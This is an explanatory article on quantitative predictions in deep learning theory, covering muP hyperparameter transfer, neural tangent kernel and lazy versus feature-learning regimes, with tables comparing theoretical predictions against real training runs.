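# Quantitative predictions from deep learning theory, tested on real training runs

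## What does it mean for a theory to predict a training run?

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers build a large mathematical function, called a neural network, and adjust its internal numbers using examples until its outputs are good. They found most of their recipes by trial and error. Researchers in deep learning theory try to derive what happens during training from mathematics. Some branches of the theory now give numerical predictions, such as the best setting for a network of a size nobody has tuned, the error a network of a given size will make on new data, or the point in training at which a new ability appears. Anyone with enough computing power can check such a prediction by training the network and comparing the result.

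### The parts of a training run

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a separate number, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the number of units in each is the network's width. Each unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width.

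The loss measures how badly a model performs by averaging a penalty over many examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%.

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. It starts from random weights, computes the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves them a little the other way:

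θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if η is too small, but if η is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can diverge. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, and most large models train with a refinement such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately.

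Training error is the network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error its error on examples the researchers held back. The two can differ a great deal, because a network with enough weights can fit its training examples exactly and still do badly on new ones. (Held-back data that researchers consult during development goes by the name of validation data.)

The learning rate and the width are hyperparameters, which people choose before training, whereas the weights change during it. The usual way to choose hyperparameters is a sweep, which means training the network from scratch several times with different values and keeping the best. A sweep over five learning rates takes five training runs. For the largest models that is too expensive, so a theory that predicted the best values would save a lot of money.

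### What a theory can predict

The simplest prediction is a single number. For example, when a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, its sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) should rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stay there. A single run can contradict this prediction.

A theory may instead predict a whole curve, such as test error against the number of training examples. It is unlikely to match an entire curve by luck, but a formula with several adjustable constants can fit many curves.

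A theory that predicts only an exponent makes a weaker prediction. Suppose the loss falls with the amount of data N as L = L∞ + A·N^(−α). A theory that gives only α predicts that each doubling of the data multiplies the remaining gap, L − L∞, by 2^(−α), but L∞ and A still have to be measured. Testing this prediction takes runs across several orders of magnitude of N, since over a short range a power law looks like many other curves.

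Some theories predict where a peak or transition occurs, such as the network size at which test error is worst or the training step at which an ability forms. The predicted location can be accurate even when the predicted height of the peak is badly wrong.

Unlike the other predictions, the claim that an optimum stays the same as the network grows doesn't give a number. Someone still has to find the best learning rate on a small network, and the theory only justifies using the same value on a large one. Testing the claim requires a sweep of learning rates at each size, because a single run doesn't show which rate is best.

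### Five checks

The same five questions sort the strong cases from the weak ones.

- What does the theory predict? "The best learning rate will not move" and "the loss will end at 2.5" are claims of very different strength, and success with one is no evidence for the other.
- What did researchers have to measure or fit first? Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, distinguish two ways to get the learning rate for a large model. One is to fit a formula to sweeps at small sizes, which is expensive and may fail outside the fitted range. The other is to derive a parameterization, a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with size, under which the optimum ought to hold still. They also point out that anyone with a fitted formula can rewrite it so that the optimum looks constant, so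 constancy alone doesn't show that a derivation did the work.
- Did the researchers fix the claim before they knew the result? If so, it is an advance prediction. An after-the-fact fit is an account of a result already known, or one whose free constants came from that result. A theory earns more from a test it could have failed than from a result its makers already had.
- How close was the tested network to practice? A two-layer network on small images is a long way from a language model. The assumptions count here too. Kalra and Barkeshli list three behind one well-known parameterization: a fixed number of training steps as width grows, weight updates that line up fully with the signals they act on, and a dataset of fixed size. Large-scale training usually breaks all three. When a prediction holds anyway, the derivation may not be the reason.
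- Would a simpler rule have predicted the same? The rival may be as crude as "change nothing" or "change one setting".

The field most often fails on the question of timing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts confirmatory research, which sets out to test a prediction, with exploratory research, which tries changes to a working baseline. Nguyen observes that successes in AI typically come from exploration, with two main exceptions: theories of very wide networks, which predict how the best hyperparameters scale with size, and the power laws that relate loss to data, compute and model size. The power laws were first found as regularities in data, and they extrapolate well even without a derivation.

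### A worked example: does the best learning rate move with width?

Yang, Hu and colleagues claimed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that many of the best hyperparameters, including the learning rate, stay nearly fixed as a network widens if it uses the maximal-update parameterization (muP), which keeps the effect of each training step on every layer independent of width. One can then tune a small proxy model and copy the settings to the large target model. Under the standard parameterization (SP), the default in common software, the best settings should change with width. The paper illustrated this with networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between width 256 and width 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold under SP and stayed stable under muP.

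Let η*(n) be the learning rate that gives the lowest final loss at width n. Under μP, η*(n) should approach a positive constant as n grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved this for linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. The proof came three years after the experiments, so it explains their results but did not predict them.

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, ran an independent test on transformers, the design behind current language models. He trained 24-layer networks on web text at widths of 128, 512 and 2,048, which is 4.7 million to 1.2 billion weights without the input and output tables, and tried five learning rates at each width. These are the validation losses, with the best at each width in bold:

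| Rule | Width | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP | 128 | 3.846 | 3.743 | **3.695** | 3.884 | 4.143 |
| muP | 512 | 3.114 | 2.993 | **2.953** | 3.221 | 3.506 |
| muP | 2,048 | 2.711 | 2.553 | **2.511** | 2.563 | 3.244 |
| SP | 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** | 3.879 | 4.030 |
| SP | 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 | 3.383 | 7.403 |
| SP | 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 | 7.477 | 7.314 |

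Under muP the bold entries form a column. Under SP they run diagonally, and that diagonal is what a refutation would look like had it turned up in the muP rows. The last SP entry also sits at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum could lie lower still. Lingle extended the sweep and found it at 2⁻¹², 64 times below the optimum at width 128. Anyone who had copied 2⁻⁶ from the small SP network to the large one would have ended at a loss of 7.247 instead of 2.574. (His SP networks also differed from the muP ones in some details of architecture, so the comparison isn't purely between scaling rules.)

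A change in the best learning rate counts against the claim only if the difference in loss is larger than the noise between runs. Lingle repeated the width-128 muP sweep with three random seeds, which fix the initial weights and other random choices. The loss at 2⁻⁶ varied by 0.002 across seeds, and the next-best rate was worse by about 0.05, so the best rate at that width is clear. Lingle ran the wider networks only once per setting, and the gaps between the best and next-best rates were about 0.04.

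The spacing of the grid matters as much, because neighbouring rates differ by a factor of four and the grid could miss a smaller drift. Fitting a parabola to the three central muP losses at each width puts the minima near 2⁻⁶·⁶, 2⁻⁶·⁷ and 2⁻⁶·¹. This estimate is crude, but it leaves room for a shift of about one and a half times. Lingle did find a drift in a larger experiment, where neighbouring rates differed by a factor of two. The best rate was 2⁻⁶ at widths 128 and 512 and 2⁻⁵ at widths 2,048 and 8,192. The claim that the best rate "does not move" is therefore false if read strictly, but using 2⁻⁶ instead of 2⁻⁵ at the largest width raised the loss by only 0.006.

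Kalra and Barkeshli supply the formula for that cost. With ν = log₂ η, the loss near its minimum is approximately

L(ν) ≈ L* + ½H(ν − ν*)²

where H is the curvature of the valley. A copied rate that misses by δ doublings costs ½Hδ², so a flat valley forgives a moving optimum and a steep one doesn't. They therefore score a sweep on three things: how well one smooth formula describes the losses at all widths and rates, whether errors in the rate matter relatively less as the network grows, and how much final loss the parameterization gives away against the best alternative. The third guards against a rule that holds the optimum still by making every network worse.

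The claim does well on most of the checks. Yang and colleagues published it two years before Lingle's sweep, it needed only one small sweep as input, and it held on a realistic architecture. It does less well against a simpler rule. Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate SP from muP in transformers trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. SP essentially matched muP on all three scores when they corrected only the learning rate of the embedding layer, the lookup table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They ran one seed per configuration, on models with up to about a billion weights. If the result holds, the prediction is right but most of the rule that came with it is unnecessary, at least for this optimizer.

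### Why averages are easier to predict than single weights or answers

Every quantity in that example is a loss, which is an average over many tokens. Researchers don't try to predict the value of a particular weight, because a given weight in one run has no counterpart in the next. Initial weights are random, and swapping two units in a hidden layer along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Averages over many units vary much less between runs. The average of n independent random terms fluctuates in proportion to 1/√n, which is why theories of very wide networks can ignore individual units.

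Loss varies little between repeated runs, but it varies more on narrower tests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss for a language model with 300 million weights when only the seeds changed. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), five runs of a smaller model had standard deviations of 0.06 or less on each of ten text collections, but 0.17 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

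Individual answers are harder to predict than the loss. A classifier reports whichever option scores highest, so a tiny change in the scores can flip its answer while barely changing the loss. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that repeated training runs of the same image classifier disagreed substantially on individual pictures, even among pictures the model classified correctly. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the extreme with two language models that each score 60% but agree on only 20% of predictions, the lowest agreement possible at that score.

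More training does not reliably remove the differences between models trained from different seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the token-by-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never regained their earlier similarity. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones.

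A skill is broader than a single answer but much narrower than everything the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that performance on a specific task can jump without warning even as overall loss improves smoothly with scale, because each task contributes very little to the average. A theory can therefore predict the loss correctly and still fail to predict that an ability will appear. Averaging doesn't guarantee a simple law either. Most aggregate statistics don't follow one, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, or at least don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

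## What does theory say happens when a network is made infinitely wide?

Random differences between units average out as a network widens, so one way to get exact predictions is to let the width n grow without bound. The limit depends on how the network's output scales as units are added. Under the usual scaling, training becomes kernel regression, an older and simpler method. Under a smaller output scale, the hidden units keep changing throughout training, and the mathematics is harder. Both results date from 2018.

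### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and suppose for simplicity that the output is one number. Close to the initial weights θ₀, calculus gives a first-order approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output on x with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes. The right-hand side is the linearized model, which is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

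Now train it on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the squared loss L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The gradient of this loss is Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ), and a step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η times that. Putting this movement into the linearized formula gives the change in the output on any input x:

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the NTK measures this by how similarly their outputs depend on the weights. When K(x, xᵢ) is large, a training step that corrects the error on xᵢ also shifts the output on x. The weights no longer appear in the equation.

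If K stays fixed, the training errors follow a simple formula. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples, and let K also be the table of kernel values between every pair of them. Each step multiplies r by (I − ηK), where I is the identity matrix, so after t steps rₜ = (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀.

When two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, the error splits into a part that both examples share and a part by which they differ. Each step multiplies the shared part by 1 − 1.5η and the other part by 1 − 0.5η, where 1.5 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of K. At η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the shared part to about a millionth of its initial size and the other part to about 6%. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that introduced the kernel, took these unequal rates as a reason to stop training early, since the slow parts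 are typically the noisier ones.

Training to the end drives the errors on the examples to zero and leaves this prediction for a new input:

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, y lists the targets, and f₀ the outputs before training. Apart from the leftover f₀ terms, this is kernel regression: a prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with weights that make the training examples come out exactly right. In the two-example case, suppose the targets are 1 and 0, the outputs start at zero, and a new input has kernel values 0.8 and 0.6 with the two examples. The weights are then 1.33 and −0.67, and the prediction is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.67.

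### When the kernel stays fixed

In a real network g(x) changes as the weights move, so K changes too. Jacot and colleagues proved that the change disappears at infinite width. In a network where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, K starts out random, because the initial weights are random, but it approaches a definite function as the layers widen and then stays there during training. One can compute that function layer by layer:

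Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) · Dₗ₊₁(x, x′) + Sₗ₊₁(x, x′), starting from Θ₁ = S₁

Sₗ is the covariance, over random initial weights, between the signals that a unit in layer l receives on inputs x and x′. Dₗ₊₁ is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes at those two signals. The S term comes from training the last layer, and the product term comes from training the layers below it. The formula depends on the network only through its depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights, so a researcher can compute the predictions without building a network.

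The theorem requires the width to be very large relative to the depth and the number of training examples. The initial weights must be random with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, the usual choice, which keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through the layers. Training steps must also be small. For plain gradient descent, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for learning rates below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K. (The limit is 1 in the two-example case. With the weights of common software, the allowed rate also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.) *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) adds that training must not include a substantial penalty on large weights, which would pull the weights away from their starting values.

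Lee and colleagues showed that, under their conditions, the difference between the network's output and the linearized model's stays below a bound proportional to 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width. The kernel's change from its initial value has a bound of the same form, so quadrupling the width halves both bounds.

### Why the weights hardly move

Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is 1/√n times a sum of n terms, one per unit. At the start of training, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is of order 1. Training coordinates the changes across units, so they add up. If every term changes by δ, the output changes by n × δ/√n = δ√n. Shifting the output by 1 therefore takes a change of only 1/√n per unit, or 1% at n = 10,000. Because each weight barely changes, the gradients barely change, and neither does the kernel.

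Lee and colleagues measured this in networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The kernel's drift fell roughly as 1/n, faster than their proof guarantees.

The effect doesn't require a wide network. It also occurs in a model with a single weight, f(w) = a(w² − 1), where the constant a sets the scale of the output. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1.

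| | a = 1 | a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that reaches the target | 1.414 | 1.005 |
| Change in the weight | 41% | 0.5% |
| Gradient 2aw, before and after | 2 → 2.83 | 200 → 201 |
| Change in the kernel (the gradient squared) | +100% | +1% |
| True output at the linearized model's solution | 1.25 | 1.0025 |

With a = 1, the linearized model is badly wrong because its solution, w = 1.5, overshoots the target by 25%. With a = 100, the error is only 0.25%. But the larger a requires a much smaller learning rate, because gradient descent on the linearized model is stable only below 2/K, which falls from 0.5 to 0.00005.

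Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this point for models in general and gave the phenomenon its name. Their criterion compares how fast the gradient changes with how fast the loss falls. For one weight and squared loss it is

κ = |f − y| · |f″| / (f′)²

evaluated at the start, and training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. In the example κ = 1/(2a), which is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.005 for a = 100. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and an output multiplier α(m), they showed that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). The usual multiplier, 1/√m, sends both terms to zero, so widening the network makes it lazy without anyone having chosen laziness. With a multiplier of 1/m, the term 1/(m·α(m)) equals 1 at every width, and the argument for laziness fails.

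Laziness matters because a lazy network can't develop new features. It can only reweight the features supplied by its random initial weights, which in the linearized model are the entries of g(x). *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy while the kernel is constant and "rich" when it changes. The rich case is more commonly called feature learning.

### The limit in which features change

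Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks that multiply the sum of their hidden units' outputs by 1/N, where N is the number of hidden units. The network's output is therefore an average over the units. For that average to change by a fixed amount, the units' contributions must change by a comparable amount, however large N is, so the weights have to move.

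Tracking N units separately is hopeless when N is huge, but it is also unnecessary. The order of the units makes no difference, so only the distribution ρ of their weights matters. As N grows and the steps shrink, Mei and colleagues proved, training with one fresh example per step approaches the equation

∂ρ/∂t = 2ξ(t) ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

where ξ(t) is the learning-rate schedule and Ψ is a landscape on which each unit moves downhill. They compare the units to the particles of a gas. The landscape depends on where all the other units are, and for this reason the equation rarely has a solution in closed form, while the kernel theory does. It still makes a checkable prediction. N doesn't appear in it, so networks of different widths should train along the same path once N is much larger than the number of weights per unit.

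Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a network with 800 hidden units, trained to distinguish two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. The distribution of the weights' lengths closely matched the equation's numerical solution at several times during training. They chose the task because its symmetry reduces the equation to one dimension, and call their examples unrealistic. According to Simon and colleagues, two other groups reached this kind of limit for shallow networks at about the same time, and later work extended it to networks of any depth under the name muP.

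Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places both limits on one scale. In a hidden layer of width n, the list of activations has a length of about √n. Suppose that a training step changes it by about nʳ. Stable training needs r between 0 and ½, and the curvature term that linearization drops has a relative size of n²ʳ⁻¹. At n = 10,000, leaving out constant factors:

| r | Relative change in activations | Neglected curvature term |
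|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 1% | 0.0001 |
| ¼ | 10% | 0.01 |
| ½ (muP) | 100% | 1 |

As n goes to infinity, every setting with r below ½ becomes lazy, and feature learning persists only at r = ½. At finite width the change is gradual. Karkada tested the range of r by training a small image network on CIFAR-10. Training behaved well for r between 0 and ½. Outside that range the error diverged or fell very slowly, and these problems were worse at larger widths.

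Chizat and colleagues showed how this difference affects learning by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same kind with three hidden units. In a two-dimensional version with 15 training points and 20 student units, small initial weights led the student's units to line up with the teacher's three directions. Large initial weights made training lazy. The student fitted the 15 points almost exactly, but its units barely moved and did not line up with the teacher's directions. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training points and 50 student units, the test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at that of the linearized model. When they widened the student, it generalized poorly under the multiplier 1/√m, but its test error stayed near zero under 1/m.

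Simon and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional version with 200 student units and varied only the output multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.1 the units clustered around the teacher's directions, and at 30 they hardly moved. Feature learning helps in both experiments because the answer depends on only three directions in the input. The experiments show that a lazy network can generalize much worse than a rich one, but they don't measure the gap on real data.

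### What the kernel theory commits itself to

The fixed kernel leads to four claims that researchers could check on real networks.

- The outputs and the loss should follow the linearized model's curve at every step. Lee and colleagues compared the two for a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 small photographs, and found close agreement. The kernel of the actual network at its initial weights gave better predictions than the infinite-width formula.
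- The kernel should be the same after training as before. Jacot and colleagues plotted it for networks of width 500 and 10,000 before training and after 200 steps. It grew noticeably at 500 and stayed almost fixed at 10,000.
- Test accuracy should equal that of kernel regression with the NTK, up to the scatter from random initial weights, which the theory also predicts. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formula throughout training. This claim is the riskiest of the four on realistic tasks, because any benefit from feature learning would break it.
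- Second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, should converge quickly. In the linearized model, plain gradient descent shrinks each part of the error at its own rate. Natural gradient descent, a second-order method, divides out the kernel, so all the parts shrink together. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, give the two conditions behind this promise. The kernel matrix must have no zero eigenvalue at the start, and the gradients must stay nearly constant over the whole region that training could reach.

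None of these claims requires fitting a constant to the trained network. However, the theorems give the rate at which the gaps shrink with width, but not a usable figure for how wide a network must be. Wenger and colleagues point out that the required width grows as the sixth power of depth in one proof, so doubling the depth requires 64 times the width, and exponentially with depth in another. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof of fast natural gradient descent requires a width that grows as the fourth power of the number of training examples. A mismatch in a network of ordinary size therefore doesn't disprove the theorems, but it does show that they don't describe that network.

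## Where did the fixed-kernel predictions fail on practical networks?

The fixed-kernel predictions seemed to hold in their first test on a realistic network. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network, an image classifier in which some connections skip over layers, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applies each of its small filters at every position in the image. The outputs of one filter form a channel, and the number of channels (1,024 here) serves as the width. The network's loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearized model, and Lee and colleagues suggested that surprisingly many realistic networks might train in the lazy regime.

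They also found that the mismatch grew with the number of training examples, although a wider network could make up for it. When they replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the two models could drift far apart late in training. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) later pointed out in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that the residual network seemed to have reached a little under 80% accuracy on its training images, and that a gap in test accuracy seemed to open towards the end. The agreement may therefore hold only for the earlier part of training.

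### The exact kernel on CIFAR-10

The infinite-width kernel gives a cleaner test than a linearized model because it doesn't depend on one network's random weights. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute it exactly for convolutional networks with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the last layer. Researchers had thought this would take too much computation. The method compares every position in one image with every position in another, for every pair of images, which takes on the order of 10¹⁵ comparisons per layer for CIFAR-10.

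They compared the kernels with real networks of 1,024 channels, under conditions that favoured the theory. They used the squared loss and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a random batch, and left out common extras such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
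|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points above any earlier fixed kernel. But the kernels mispredicted the networks' accuracy in both directions, beating the shallowest networks and losing to the deepest. Extra depth raised the accuracy of the network without pooling from 60% to 76%, while its kernel stayed between 64% and 66%. With pooling, the kernel trailed the network by five to seven points at every depth from four layers up. Nobody had adjusted the kernels to match these networks, so their accuracies were advance predictions. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the lazy regime probably can't fully explain why neural networks succeed.

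### Architecture and training recipe

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to three architectures and then varied the training recipe. Their base case used a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, again on CIFAR-10. They also trained 64 copies of each network from different random seeds and averaged the outputs. The test accuracies under the standard parameterization were:

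| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers of width 2,048 | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers of 512 channels, no pooling | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| The same with pooling | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

The fully connected network (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer) scored ten points below its kernel, but the average of 64 such networks matched it. The single network's deficit therefore came mostly from variation caused by random initial weights, which the theory allows for. A single pooled network scored three points above its kernel, and averaging increased the lead to seven, so random variation can't explain the difference.

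They then tried two things that most practitioners use, large learning rates (up to 32 times the theorems' limit) and weight decay. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the kernel's regularization penalizes their distance from their starting values. Either change can make even wide networks behave differently from the kernel, and each usually raised accuracy by a point or two. Weight decay helped far more when they combined it with early stopping. In a convolutional network without pooling, this time with the NTK's own scaling of the weights, the combination raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, nine points above the kernel.

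Part of the gap depends on how the images are prepared. The 2020 study also tested whitening, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. A tuned version raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%. A pooled network with the same kind of preparation reached 84.9%, 1.7 points higher.

In a further experiment by Lee and colleagues, the benefit of sharing filters appeared only far from the lazy regime. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting an image shifts its activations. In an infinitely wide network without pooling, this property provably has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images and found that a wide network of this kind lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, which lacks the property. A narrower version with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

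### Networks against their own linearized models

Samarin and colleagues took two standard image classifiers and compared each with its linearization at several widths. LeNet has about 60,000 weights and AlexNet about 60 million. The data were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and photographs of ten kinds of snake from ImageNet, a large image collection. They chose hyperparameters by the accuracy of the real network and tried other learning rates for the linearized one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at ordinary width and after widening, 60-fold for LeNet and fourfold for AlexNet:

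| Network and data | Linearized | Real | Linearized, widened | Real, widened | Gap before and after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on digits | 93.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 6.0 → 0.5 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 20.2 → 13.2 |
| AlexNet on snakes | 35.2 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 18.6 → 17.8 |

On the digits, the linearized LeNet of ordinary width did about as well as a linear classifier on the raw pixels, so its random features added almost nothing. Its outputs diverged from the real network's at the start of training. Widening brought the two closer and nearly closed the accuracy gap on the digits. It hardly helped AlexNet, although a fourfold widening is modest and the snake test set has only 500 images. Each result comes from a single run. For comparison, Chizat and colleagues had measured gaps of 28 and 34 points on CIFAR-10 with two larger classifiers,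 both several times wider than usual.

These figures probably overstate what the infinite-width limit loses, because the linearized models often failed to fit even their training data. The linearized LeNet classified only 43% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. With 50,000 images and ten outputs each, it had to satisfy 500,000 equations with 60,000 parameters. Wider versions had enough parameters, but their equations were so nearly redundant that SGD made little progress on some of them. Lee and colleagues met the same problem in 2020 with a linearized pooled network. After more than ten million steps, it had not reached 90% accuracy on the training images, and it scored about 70% on the test images, compared with 77% for the exact kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues spread so widely that some parts of the error shrank about a thousand times more slowly than they would have without pooling.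 The comparison with the exact kernel avoids this problem, so its gaps of five to seven points are a better estimate of what the limit loses.

### What happens to the kernel during training

The theory's central assumption is that the kernel stays put, and Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, checked this directly. They trained a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 inputs each. The target depended mainly on one hidden direction in the input. They computed the eigenvalues of the kernel before and after training, and compared the test error with that of the lazy model:

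| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Kernel eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged overall |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged overall |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | One large outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large values (a heavy tail) |
| Lazy model | – | 0.319 | Fixed by definition |

With small steps, the kernel's eigenvalues kept their distribution and the network did slightly worse than the lazy model. With large steps, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the hidden direction in the target. The network had learned the relevant feature, and its error fell well below the lazy model's. So the same architecture can behave like a kernel method or outperform one, depending on the optimizer and the learning rate. The width was comparable to the number of examples, which is closer to practice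 than the infinite-width limit, but the data were artificial.

A fixed kernel also implies how fast error falls as the training set grows. Wenger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran as evidence that the NTK predicts this rate poorly for finite networks.

### Three practical consequences

A theory can be inexact and still be useful in practice, so Wenger and colleagues tested three of the kernel theory's predictions for practitioners on networks of realistic width.

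The proof that natural gradient descent converges quickly requires the gradients to stay nearly constant, with a suitably scaled measure of their change no higher than ½. Researchers tested this condition by moving the weights to random points on the edge of the region that training might reach. In a two-layer network with only 16 training points, the measure was still above ½ at a width of ten million. The change in the gradients shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes a network 64 times wider. In a ten-layer residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measure was many orders of magnitude above ½, and it rose with more data. These results remove the guarantee of fast convergence, but they don't show that the optimizer would be slow, because the proof's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary and the test didn't measure speed.

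The second promise concerned uncertainty estimates. The setting was a contextual bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for its own pick. One standard method gives each option a score

u = f + γ·√v

where f is the network's predicted reward, v is its estimated variance, and γ sets how strongly the algorithm favours options it knows little about. The kernel theory supplies a formula for γ that comes with a guarantee of near-optimal performance. At ordinary widths, though, γ quickly grew so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. On standard benchmark datasets this rule came second to last, ahead of only random choice and often no better than it. Raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best, although a user would have to find that value by trial. A statistical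 method that learned the scale of the uncertainty from the data came close without a search.

Wide networks should also forget less when they learn a series of tasks, because weights that barely move can't disturb much of what the network learned earlier. This held for a two-layer network on rotated digits, where forgetting fell with width and the relative change in the weights approached zero. It failed for residual networks on three sets of photographs. After five passes through each task's data, wider networks seemed to forget less, but mainly because they had learned less. The study measures forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, so a network that falls from 60% to 50% counts as forgetting less than one that falls from 90% to 75%, although the second ends with higher accuracy. When each task got fifty passes, forgetting no longer fell with width, and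 the weights still moved a long way even in networks wider than people normally use.

### Feature learning or the optimizer?

The usual explanation for these failures is that real networks learn features, which a fixed kernel can't do. The results of Samarin and colleagues fit this explanation, since widening nearly closed the gap on digits but not on the harder photographs, where learned features should matter more. The outlying eigenvalue that Wang and colleagues observed is more direct evidence, because it shows a learned feature appearing in the same runs where the error drops.

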